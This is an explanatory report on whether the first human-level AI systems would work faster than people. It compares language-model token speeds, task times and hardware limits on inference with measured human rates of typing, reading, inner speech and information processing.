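# Would the first human-level AI systems run much faster than people? Thinking speed, tree search and the time that capability costs

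## What would it mean for an AI system to run faster than a person?

A human-level AI is a system that does most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. Many writers call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they differ on whether speed belongs in the definition. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* describes AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. That definition covers the quality and breadth of the work but not its speed. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, includes speed in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he describes a "powerful AI" that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

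Anyone who uses Amodei's definition has already assumed that the system is fast. Under the plainer definition, a system that could draft contracts or debug software to a professional standard would count as human-level even if it took a week to do what a person does in a day. Whether the first human-level systems would be fast or slow depends on how they produce their work.

### How a language model writes

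The strongest general AI systems today are built around large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models handle text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, based on the figure of 1.33 tokens per word that Jacob Steinhardt used in his 2023 forecast *What will GPT 2030 look like*.

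To produce a token, the computer runs the text so far through all the layers of the network. This run, called a forward pass, gives a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In an example from *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023), the model may predict "student" after "I am a", and the next pass takes "I am a student" as its input.

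Each forward pass must wait for the previous one to finish, because its input includes the token that the previous pass produced. The tokens in the prompt, the text that a user supplies, all exist from the start, so the hardware can process them in parallel. *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) accordingly treats "prompt encoding" as a separate phase, which comes before the one in which every new token needs its own forward pass. A model can therefore read a long document much faster than it could write one.

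*Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains that a model producing one token per forward pass needs *n* steps in series to write *n* tokens, however much parallel hardware is available. Producing several tokens per pass reduces the number of steps. In *K-Forcing*, Tang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce four tokens in each pass, which made text generation about 2.4 to 3.5 times faster with a modest loss of quality. Each group of four still has to wait for the group before it.

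### One copy, many copies and the finished job

Serial speed is the number of tokens a second that one running copy of a model produces when each token depends on those before it. Throughput is the total number of tokens a second from all the copies running on a machine or fleet. Throughput can be much higher than serial speed because the same hardware can work on many requests at once. Ege Erdil's post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimated that a typical large model on the chips of its day could produce about 50 tokens a second in sequence, or one every 20 milliseconds. Erdil added that this did not limit total output, since the hardware could process many other requests in the same 20 milliseconds.

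Neither number is enough to work out when a customer will receive the work. That depends on the task time, which is the clock time from receiving a task to delivering an acceptable result, including any waiting. A system's speed advantage is a skilled person's task time divided by the system's, for work of equal quality. A system with a speed advantage of 10 delivers in a tenth of the person's time, and one with a speed advantage below 1 delivers later than the person.

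Suppose a company runs 2,000 copies of a system, each writing 60 tokens a second. That is about 45 words a second, compared with perhaps one for a person typing quickly. One copy is given a job that takes an expert an hour. It reasons at length, drops two approaches that fail, and writes 300,000 tokens one after another, which takes 83 minutes. Its software tests take another 15, so it finishes in 98 minutes, 38 minutes later than the expert would. But if all 2,000 copies work on separate jobs of this kind, together they complete about 1,220 an hour, while a thousand experts would complete 1,000. Whether a manager would call this system fast therefore depends on whether they need to clear a long backlog or get one particular job back soon.

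The definition of speed advantage requires equal quality, which is important because a quick answer that somebody then has to repair is not a finished task. Steinhardt warned that a future language model would have a different mix of skills from a person and would fail at some things people find easy, and suggested picturing a "sped-up worker" rather than a sped-up human.

The comparison also depends on whether one measures the time a person spends working on a task or the time someone else waits for the result. In interviews for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, using software tools), practitioners remarked that an agent taking five minutes was still more than ten times faster than giving the task to somebody on the team. They were referring to short-staffed teams and tasks that were secondary to people's main duties,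 where a request would spend much of that time in a queue. The agent's faster turnaround helps whoever is waiting, but it is little evidence of how fast the colleague works after starting the task.

### Task time as a sum

The example of the 98-minute job follows a simple equation:

$$\text{task time} = (\text{tokens in sequence} \times \text{seconds per token}) + \text{waiting time}$$

Tokens in sequence are those on the longest chain in which each token depends on the ones before it. If five copies each write a 40,000-token attempt at the same time, the company pays for 200,000 tokens, but the work takes only as long as writing 40,000. Seconds per token is one divided by the serial speed. Waiting time is any time when the model produces nothing that the task needs, such as while a program compiles, a web page loads, a laboratory experiment runs or a person has yet to approve the next step.

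The number of tokens depends mostly on the model and the problem, while the seconds per token depend heavily on the hardware, so the same model can run slowly on one machine and quickly on another while doing the same thinking. MIT News describes an experiment in which a researcher named de Varda gave the same problems to human volunteers and to reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. To compare their effort, he timed the people but counted the models' tokens, because the models' processing time would have reflected the hardware more than the effort.

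A product launch in August 2026 shows the effect of the waiting term. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) offered the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras (2026), which makes the chips behind the service, reported that whole tasks were completed 5.6 times faster on a sample of legal, financial and engineering work of matched quality. The speedup was 6.9 times on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test on which the model's own writing takes up most of the time.

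One can work backwards from these figures. Let *w* be the share of the original task time that went on waiting, and suppose that the text really did come 14 times faster and that the number of tokens stayed the same. Then

$$\frac{1}{5.6} = \frac{1-w}{14} + w,$$

which gives a *w* of about 0.12. On that reckoning a one-hour job held 53 minutes of writing and 7 of waiting. The new chips cut the writing to less than 4 minutes and left the 7 alone, so that waiting now took up most of the job, and even infinitely fast text could not have made such jobs more than about 9 times faster. The estimate is rough. Fourteen is the maximum and the typical gain may have been lower, in which case waiting explains less of the shortfall. Both companies also have a product to sell. But nobody disputes the arithmetic, and it applies to any system that has to use tools.

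### The break-even point

The equation also gives the number of tokens that a system can write before it becomes slower than a person. For a job that takes a skilled person one hour, ignoring waiting time for now, a system that runs at 60 tokens a second can write 60 × 3,600 = 216,000 tokens in sequence, or about 160,000 words. That rate is close to the standard speed that OpenAI's announcement implies for GPT-5.6 Sol (750 divided by 14 is about 54). At 750 tokens a second, the system can write 2.7 million tokens, or about two million words.

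The allowance shrinks in proportion if the system is supposed to be much faster than the person and not merely level:

| Speed advantage on a one-hour job | Tokens available at 60 a second | Tokens available at 750 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same time as the person) | 216,000 | 2,700,000 |
| 10 | 21,600 | 270,000 |
| 100 | 2,160 | 27,000 |

So whether a system can work at 100 times human speed depends partly on how much it needs to write. At 60 tokens a second, it would have to do an hour of expert work in about 1,600 words, including its reasoning.

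Time spent waiting for tools leaves less time to generate tokens. If tools take 20 minutes of the hour, the break-even allowance falls to 144,000 tokens at the lower speed and 1.8 million at the higher. If they take more than six minutes, the system can't be ten times faster than a person at any token speed.

An AI system that writes faster than a person can still take longer to finish a short task. At 60 tokens a second, it can write only 1,800 tokens in the time a person takes to do a 30-second task, and fewer if anything else causes delay. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, describes a clear but extreme case in which an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job that should take a person with basic computer skills under 30 seconds. The leading agents in the study also took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, though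 those agents are now more than a year old.

Task time also includes failed attempts, because a task isn't finished until there is an acceptable result. If a system succeeds half the time, and someone can immediately tell which attempts failed, it needs two attempts on average, so its expected task time is double that of a single attempt.

This is one reason to be careful with the time horizon, a widely quoted measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50%. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. METR says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully, and it gives no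 exact times because they vary so much with the provider and the set-up. That comparison leaves out the tasks that the agents fail, which may be the ones on which more thinking would have helped.

### The dispute, and what hangs on it

One side expects the first human-level AI systems to run many times faster than people. Amodei imagines millions of copies, each running at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he allows that the physical world or the software they use may slow them down. The essayist Gwern points out in *LLMs can be faster* that no law of nature limits machines to the pace of human thought, so AI systems could end up much faster than people even if they were not much more intelligent.

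The other side expects the first human-level systems to give up speed to reach human ability. Developers can often get better answers from a model by giving it more inference-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while working on a problem. The model might write a long chain of thought, setting out its reasoning before it answers, or use tree search, exploring several possible continuations step by step and spending more effort on the promising ones. If the final gains needed to reach human level come from methods like these, the early systems could be slow. They might become fast only later, through better hardware or through distillation, which trains a model to give directly the results that a slower procedure reaches.

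The answer matters most for how fast AI systems could do research, especially AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that once AI systems can fully automate AI research, software improvements alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster on a fixed amount of hardware, although experiments and training runs would slow it.

In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a 2023 talk, Tom Davidson put illustrative numbers on the labour that such a system could add. The chips that trained it might run 40 million forward passes a second, at a time when AI laboratories employed hundreds of researchers. Davidson granted that the first such systems might need a thousand passes, thinking step by step, to match one second of human work, but said the increase in labour would still be dramatic. At that rate, the chips would match the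 total output of 40,000 people working around the clock. Each copy would be much slower than a person, though. At 60 passes a second, it would need nearly 17 hours to do an hour of human work.

How much that staff could achieve depends on how far research divides into separate pieces. Thousands of copies can test thousands of ideas at once, but when each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra copies do not make the work finish sooner. Davidson thought the strongest objection to rapid progress was that researchers have to wait for large experiments, some of which take weeks or months, though he did not think it decisive. OpenAI describes a shorter wait in its own research, where researchers commonly run a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning. The company expects its faster service to allow several rounds within a working day.

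If a round of research takes a human team ten hours of thinking and ten hours of experiments, a system that thinks ten times faster finishes it in 11 hours, and one that thinks a hundred times faster finishes in just over 10. Faster thinking alone can't halve the 20-hour total, because the experiments still take ten hours. A system that needs a thousand passes to match one second of human thinking, as in Davidson's handicap, and runs 60 passes a second would need about 177 hours, more than a week.

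## How fast do people think, and do chip speeds settle the comparison?

A language model's speed can be stated in tokens per second, but nobody can count the steps of someone else's thinking. Writers who compare the two have instead used rates that researchers can measure, such as how fast people type, talk or read. How much faster the model seems depends on which rate they choose.

### Words a minute

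Typing is the slowest of these. The New York Times (2024) reported that a team in Finland analysed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers, who averaged 51 words a minute, with a small fraction typing 120 or more. In *What will GPT 2030 look like*, Steinhardt used rates of 160 words a minute for speaking and 300 for reading, both from a 2009 review by Rayner and Clifton. He put listening at about 400, since people can follow recorded speech at two or more times its normal pace.

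For thinking, Steinhardt used 380 words a minute, a rate of inner speech from Korba's *The Rate of Inner Speech* (1990), which his post dates to 2016. Korba had people solve verbal problems silently while electrodes recorded faint activity in their speech muscles. The volunteers reported the clipped inner speech they had used on each problem, then expanded it into a full statement of how they had solved it. Counting the words in the clipped version gives Steinhardt's 380 words a minute, while counting those in the full statements gives about 4,200.

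Steinhardt chose 380 because most of the rates he had found were between 300 and 400. A reasoning model writes out much of its chain of thought in full, though, so the larger number, which counts the words a person would need to spell out the same thinking, may be the better comparison. But people who explain their reasoning afterwards may add steps they never went through. Both counts also rely on people's reports about their own minds, and some people report hardly any inner speech.

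Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) found in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions* that people produce whole sentences faster silently than aloud, because they don't have to move the mouth and tongue. They too relied on volunteers timing themselves, and called for physical measurements to check the result.

At 1.33 tokens per word, the rates convert as follows. The last column compares each with a model that writes 60 tokens a second.

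| Human activity | Words a minute | Tokens a second | Model's speed as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, average | 51 | 1.1 | 53 |
| Typing, expert | 120 | 2.7 | 23 |
| Speaking | 160 | 3.5 | 17 |
| Reading | 300 | 6.7 | 9 |
| Inner speech, clipped | 380 | 8.4 | 7 |
| Listening to speeded-up speech | 400 | 8.9 | 7 |
| Inner speech, spelled out in full | 4,200 | 93 | 0.6 |

So the same model is 53 times as fast as a person or somewhat slower, depending on which row of the table is used. The conversion from words to tokens is also uncertain. Steinhardt suspected that 1.5 or even 2 tokens per word might be more realistic. At 2 tokens per word, clipped inner speech runs at 12.7 tokens a second, and the model is less than 5 times as fast, down from 7.

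He also warned that a model's words and a person's aren't directly comparable. Models write things that people produce slowly, such as code or an argument with references, so a word count understates their lead. But models are also verbose, so each of their words conveys less.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at Caltech, wanted a measure that would also cover activities without words. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they estimated how many bits of information people handle per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits are a choice among 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000, such options. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is about 10 bits a second.

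The calculation for an expert typist is

$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{second}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}$$

English carries only about one bit per character, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys, because a reader can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to type random characters.

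Other activities gave similar results. One champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the champion took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits a second. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards took in 226 bits in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. Someone who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits a second. Zheng and Meister concluded that perception, movement and thought all run at roughly 10 bits a second. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, described the limit to Scientific American as "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation".

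If a five-letter word holds five bits, 10 bits a second is two words a second, or 2.7 tokens a second. This is the expert typist's row of the table converted to other units, so it isn't an independent check on the table.

The figure of 10 bits a second is also very rough. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 to 50 bits a second, with reading at 28 to 45 and recognizing objects at 30 to 50. For speech they cite 39 bits a second from a study of 17 languages, although the formula used for the typist gives only 13 for a lecturer speaking 160 words a minute. They want to explain why the senses gather data about 100 million times faster than people act on it, and they call a tenfold discrepancy "nothing dramatic" by comparison. But it matters a great deal when comparing people with AI. At the same five bits per word, a model that writes 60 tokens a second is 45 times faster than a person at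 5 bits a second and only 4.5 times faster than a person at 50.

Critics have mostly objected to what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculated that it takes about 465 bits a second to describe fourteen joints or joint groups, each with ten possible positions and sampled ten times a second.

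That figure probably overstates how much control walking takes. It was calculated as if every joint could move to any position each tenth of a second, but a walker's next posture is largely predictable from the last. Zheng and Meister avoided the same mistake with letters by counting one bit per character.

Meister accepts that the study covered mostly conscious activity. He told Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that faster unconscious processing is possible in principle but he had seen no evidence of it. The study tries to show how little a brain may absorb unconsciously, using the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. If their visual system learned perfectly that edges came in a 40-degree range instead of 180, it gained only about two bits.

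Office work and research are mostly conscious, so for a comparison with AI systems, the kind of task in the sample matters more than the dispute about walking. Typing, memorising cards and playing video games all require a steady stream of responses. A mathematician who thinks for an hour and then writes "the conjecture is false" has produced only a few bits, and their rate measures very little of the work. Colin Camerer, an economist at Caltech, suggested to Neith that researchers should next study much more complicated tasks that people can learn to do extraordinarily well. Frederick Eberhardt, a philosopher there, pointed out that AI systems process vastly more than 10 bits a second and still produce only "a glimmer" of what people can do. That may or may not still be a fair description of AI, but his comparison is a good reason not to treat an information rate as a rate of useful thought.

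The estimate is still used. Cook (2026) repeats it in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, a review of how brains store memories, and describes it as an average over activities such as speaking, reading and typing.

### The hours in a week

None of these rates accounts for rest. Someone who does intensive work for six hours a day, five days a week, works 30 of the week's 168 hours. A system that ran all week would work 5.6 times as many hours, so at the same pace it would get 5.6 times as much done. If it also wrote 17 times as fast, it could write about 95 times as many words in a week.

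Customers get more of this gain on longer jobs. On a one-hour job there is no gain, because the person doesn't need to stop. Suppose instead that the job takes 30 hours of work and both start at nine on Monday morning. The person finishes late on Friday afternoon, about 104 hours later. The system, working at the same pace without a break, finishes at three on Tuesday afternoon, which makes it 3.5 times faster. On a job that takes the person ten such weeks, the system is about 5.4 times faster.

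Task time already includes nights and weekends, so multiplying a comparison of task times by 5.6 would count them twice. The gain from working nights and weekends also shrinks whenever a system has to wait for people. If it needs a manager's approval on Friday evening and the manager returns on Monday, it loses the weekend too.

### The clock-speed argument

Comparing the parts of brains and computers gives a much larger number. Neurons typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while the clock of a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. Signals travel at about 200 million metres a second through computers and about 100 metres a second through fast nerve fibres, a ratio of two million. Some people conclude from numbers like these that an AI system would think a million times faster than a person, and would do a person's year of thinking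 in 32 seconds.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "speed superintelligence" to a system that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. His simplest example is a brain emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain in detail, running on fast hardware. The argument is strongest for emulations because they would go through the same steps as the original brain. An emulation's thoughts would be as good as the brain's, and it wouldn't need more of them. If each step took a millionth of the time, so would the whole train of thought.

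Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that the ratio doesn't carry over to language models, which are not emulations, because a chip does nothing useful for thinking in a single tick. On Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next level takes 200 to 350. A neural network's basic operation is multiplying two grids of numbers. Even the smallest such multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on that chip, or more than 6,000 ticks, and a forward pass needs many of them in sequence. Erdil estimated that large models run at 50 tokens a second, which is within the range at which neurons fire. At that rate, each token takes about 28 million ticks.

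In the discussion under the post, Erdil noted that computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, but he estimated that a language model writes text only about 20 times faster. The chips run at the same clock speed in both cases, so clock speed cannot be what determines the size of the lead. Chess supports the same conclusion. He recalled that in 1997, programs on home computers needed orders of magnitude more thinking time than the best players to match them.

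A single firing of a neuron is not a step of thought either. According to *Artificial Stupidity*, the brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, long enough for a fast neuron to fire ten times. The million-fold ratio therefore uses the wrong unit for both the brain and the machine. If we instead compare useful steps, say 100 milliseconds for a person to take in a picture and 20 for a machine to produce a token, the machine is five times faster, and even those two steps are not the same kind of work.

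Erdil preferred to compare the total arithmetic that brains and chips perform. He estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the same as Nvidia's H100 chip, and calculated that this much computing power could run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which these models thought faster than people.

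That goes too far, because estimates of the brain's arithmetic vary widely (*Artificial Stupidity* cites one by Bostrom of up to 10<sup>17</sup>), and people can't use their neurons to run a language model. Total arithmetic is also a better guide to throughput than to how long a task takes.

### How close could hardware come to the limit?

Clock speeds do not describe today's systems, but they may indicate what is possible. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests judging human intelligence on a scale from zero to what is physically possible, and the brain's speed may be low on that scale.

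An engineer who works on AI chips argued in reply to Erdil's post that ordinary AI chips run networks slowly relative to their clock speeds because they reuse the same circuits for different parts of a network. The brain has separate wiring for each connection, and a machine could copy this by having a multiplying circuit for every connection in the network. The engineer calculated that, for a model with 175 billion connections, such a machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 and would run one to two million times faster than the brain.

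Erdil answered that size also causes delays. A single chip with 10<sup>15</sup> such circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to travel a kilometre, so one clock for the whole chip could tick only about 300,000 times a second, and each layer of the network still could not start until the one before it had finished. The engineer replied that nobody would build a single chip that size. The circuits would instead be spread over thousands of small chips, each with its own fast clock, joined by optical links. Signals would still have to travel the distance between chips for every token.

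The engineer's own figures also give a speedup of less than a million. He estimated that a person who reacts in 300 milliseconds has time for 187 layers of neurons in sequence. Hardware that took ten ticks per layer would need to tick 6.25 billion times a second to do the same a million times faster. The H100 ticks 1.755 billion times a second, so the speedup would be about 280,000.

Even that would be a remarkable machine, and nothing in the exchange shows that physics forbids it. But the engineer did not expect anyone to build it, because the same silicon and power earn far more when many users share slower hardware. He also thought the physical world would limit research at much smaller speedups. His argument is therefore about a machine that somebody could build at enormous expense, and it helps little in predicting how fast the first human-level systems will run. Similarly, the first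 emulation might run no faster than the brain it copied, or a good deal slower if it ran on general-purpose chips.

### Choosing a yardstick

Reading speed is the right comparison when a person has to keep up with a model's output. A user who reads an answer as it appears needs about 7 tokens a second and gains little from more. A supervisor who must read everything can't keep up with a model that writes 60 tokens a second, which is about nine times as fast as a person reads.

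Typing speed is useful for estimating how soon a text will be on the page once somebody knows what it should contain. The estimate of 10 bits per second is more useful for judging how closely people can direct machines. At that rate, someone who steers a system by choosing from 1,000 equally likely options can make about one choice a second, however fast the system runs.

The two ways of counting inner speech, which seems the natural measure of how fast people reason, give results that differ by a factor of eleven. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how much thinking a person does per word, or how many tokens a model needs for the same amount, and a better measurement of inner speech wouldn't resolve that.

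Task time avoids that difficulty because it can be measured without counting thoughts. Suppose a lawyer takes three hours to write a 1,500-word memo. That is about 8 words a minute, far below typing speed, because most of the time goes on thinking. A model that could write an equally good memo without reasoning first, at 60 tokens a second, would produce the roughly 2,000 tokens in 33 seconds and be more than 300 times faster. If it first had to write 400,000 tokens of reasoning, it would take nearly two hours and be only 1.6 times faster. Its token speed and every row of the table would be the same in both cases.

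## What limits how fast a language model can produce text?

At 60 tokens a second, each forward pass takes about 17 milliseconds. Arithmetic usually accounts for only part of that time. The chips also have to read the model's weights from memory and pass results to one another, and these steps cause most of the limits on serial speed.

### Inside a forward pass

A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers, or matrices. These numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters, and they are set by training. A model might have 70 billion weights arranged in 80 layers. The computer represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass needs about two operations per weight.

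Most providers run this work on graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, divides the time into four parts:

- reading the weights from the chip's main memory into the circuits that do the calculations
- the arithmetic itself
- sending intermediate results between chips, if the model runs on several
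- fixed delays, such as the time it takes to start an operation, which stay the same however little data there is

A chip can read the next weights while it calculates with the last ones, so the slower of reading and arithmetic sets the pace.

### One user leaves the chip almost idle

The memory next to a chip's calculating circuits is fast but far too small to hold a language model, so the chip has to read all the weights from its main memory for every new token. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) calculates the resulting speed limit for Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the chip reads 14.2 gigabytes per token. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, reads 1,008 gigabytes a second, so each token takes at least 14.1 milliseconds, which allows about 71 tokens a second. The post's program took 15.4 milliseconds, so good software can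 come close to this limit on that card.

The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the model's weights from memory. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) compares the two for a model with 14 gigabytes of weights on an A100 chip. Reading the weights at 2,039 gigabytes a second takes about 7 milliseconds, which allows 145 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token is 14 billion operations, which the chip can do in less than 0.05 milliseconds at 312 trillion operations a second. With one user, the circuits that do the arithmetic are idle more than 99% of the time.

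The speed limit for one user on one chip is therefore

$$\text{tokens per second} \leq \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{size of the weights}},$$

where memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read in a second. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, which would allow 24 tokens a second if the model fitted in its memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that no single chip with this kind of memory can give one user more than a few tens of tokens a second on such a model. Storing each weight in one byte doubles the limit, at some risk to quality.

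### Sharing the chip

Providers use the idle circuits by grouping requests from many users into a batch. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user's next token. Total output rises almost in proportion to the number of users until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. *How fast can an LLM go?* puts that point at about 295 tokens per pass on an H100 with one-byte weights.

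Sharing a chip slows each user a little, because the chip also has to read each user's KV cache, a record of that user's text so far. The same post gives an example in which 64 users share a 70-billion-weight model on two H100s, with an average of 1,536 tokens of text each. Each pass reads 69.3 gigabytes of weights and 16.1 gigabytes of KV caches, which takes 12.75 milliseconds. Each user gets 78 tokens a second, compared with about 96 for a single user, and the two chips produce about 5,000 in total. Sharing therefore slows each user by less than a fifth and makes each token roughly 52 times cheaper. Real systems mostly reach 20 to 50% of these theoretical speeds.

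The loss is larger when the texts are long. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), the technical paper behind Epoch AI's summary, gives the example of Mistral Large 2, whose record takes up about 360 kilobytes per token. A user with 100,000 tokens of text has a record of 36 gigabytes, compared with 244 gigabytes for the weights. With more than about seven such users, the chips spend longer reading records than weights, and a bigger batch doesn't help. This matters for models that reason at length, because their own reasoning adds to the record. Some newer designs compress the record, and DeepSeek-V3 needs only about 60 kilobytes per token.

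A provider can choose very different points on this trade-off with the same hardware. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study by Nvidia's research division, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated how fast 128 chips similar to the company's Blackwell processors could run DeepSeek-V3. With short texts, the chips could give a single user 661 tokens a second, or serve some 88,000 users at 17 tokens a second each, for a total of 1.5 million tokens a second.

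### Steinhardt's rule

More chips can also make each user's text come faster. If two chips each hold half of every matrix, each has half as much to read. In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt worked out how much speed a provider could gain this way.

Suppose each chip holds a square block of a matrix, with *m* weights on each side, and handles one token for each of *b* users. For one multiplication, at two bytes per number, the chip has to

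- do 2*m*²*b* arithmetic operations
- read 2*m*² bytes of weights
- read or write 4*mb* bytes of the users' data, which also has to travel over the network.

Start with blocks and batches just big enough to keep the chip fully busy, so that the arithmetic takes as long as moving the data. Then divide both *m* and *b* by *k*:

$$\text{arithmetic} = \frac{2m^2b}{k^3}, \qquad \text{data} = \frac{2m^2 + 4mb}{k^2}$$

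The arithmetic falls by a factor of *k*³ but the data by only *k*². Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic, so the multiplication finishes only *k*² times sooner. The arithmetic takes *k*³ times less time than before, so the calculating circuits are busy for only 1/*k* of the multiplication's running time.

With *k* = 2, for example, each matrix is spread over four times as many chips and each batch is half the size. A pass takes a quarter of the time, so it uses the same total chip time. But it serves half as many users, so each token costs twice as much. With *k* = 3, the model produces text nine times faster at three times the cost per token.

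In this calculation, speed depends on how many matrix multiplications have to happen one after another, which depends on the number of layers. The width of the matrices doesn't matter, because a provider can always spread a wider matrix over more chips.

Steinhardt applied this to machines with eight A100s each. When the network is the bottleneck, his formula for one multiplication is

$$t = \frac{8C^2N}{B^2\,(M - B/\sqrt{N})}.$$

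Here *C* is the chip's arithmetic speed (312 trillion operations a second), *M* its memory bandwidth (2 terabytes a second), *N* the number of chips per machine (8) and *B* the network bandwidth of each machine (2 terabytes a second). The result is 1.2 microseconds, or millionths of a second. He expected real chips to reach 30 to 50% of their rated speed. At 40%, the multiplication takes 3 microseconds, and a fixed delay of 1.5 microseconds brings the total to 4.5. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, needs about 160 multiplications in sequence, so a pass takes about 0.7 milliseconds, which would be roughly 1,400 tokens a second.

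This estimate depends on several generous assumptions. It requires 512 to 2,048 chips working on one model, and it assumes that batching makes every operation efficient, although Steinhardt acknowledged that this was not true of the step that reads the users' records. The most important assumption is the network speed. Steinhardt assumed 2 terabytes a second for a high-end network, but Erdil's paper gives 400 gigabytes a second for a standard Nvidia machine with eight H100s. At that speed, Steinhardt's formula gives 21 microseconds per multiplication. With the same allowances for efficiency and delay, the pass takes almost 9 milliseconds, or about 115 tokens a second.

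The fixed delay also limits how far *k* can usefully be raised, as Steinhardt noted. With *k* = 2, the 3 microseconds of useful work shrink to 0.75, but the delay is still 1.5, so the whole multiplication takes half as long instead of a quarter. However many chips the provider adds, the pass's 160 delays of 1.5 microseconds still take 0.24 milliseconds, so the pass can't become more than three times faster.

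### Why Erdil's estimate was so much lower

Erdil's 2024 post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* put the fastest possible pass at 20 milliseconds, almost 30 times longer than Steinhardt's. He took a model with about 100 layers and two multiplications in sequence per layer, and allowed 100 microseconds for each:

$$200 \times 100\ \mu\text{s} = 20\ \text{ms},$$

which gives his 50 tokens a second.

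A multiplication takes 100 microseconds on an A100 if it has to use most of the chip's arithmetic capacity. But a provider that cares about speed can leave its chips partly idle, and Steinhardt's rule shows how much it can gain by doing so. At Erdil's minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, two hundred multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second.

The assumption that providers would keep their chips busy was wrong. In a 2025 paper, Erdil cites 2024 speeds on Nvidia chips of about 150 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B and 400 for the much smaller Llama 3 8B. He also calculates that a sensible set-up for the 70B model would use only about 17% of the chips' arithmetic capacity. In 2026 OpenAI offered 750 tokens a second on specialised chips, which is 15 times his original limit of 50.

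### Fixed delays stop the rule

Providers can generate text faster by using chips less efficiently, but communication between chips limits how far they can take this, as Erdil explains in a 2025 paper. When several chips share a multiplication, each has only part of the answer, and they must combine their parts before the next multiplication can start. Each message between chips takes about a microsecond, however short it is, and using more chips requires more messages.

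In the simplest version of his model, *N* chips form a grid, and the results travel twice around a ring of √*N* chips after each multiplication. A model with *L* layers needs four multiplications in sequence per layer. If the batch is small enough for reading to take longer than arithmetic, the time per token is

$$T = 4L \times 2\,\mu\text{s} \times (\sqrt{N} - 1) + \frac{R}{N},$$

where *R* is the time one chip would take to read all the weights. More chips shorten the reading but lengthen the delays, so there is a number of chips that gives the highest possible speed, even for a provider with unlimited money.

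For a model with 70 billion two-byte weights and 80 layers, *R* is about 42 milliseconds on an H100. The formula then gives:

| Chips | Reading (ms) | Network delay (ms) | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 12.2 | 82 |

Text generation is fastest with 26 chips. With 400, it is slightly slower than with four, because the chips spend almost all their time waiting for one another.

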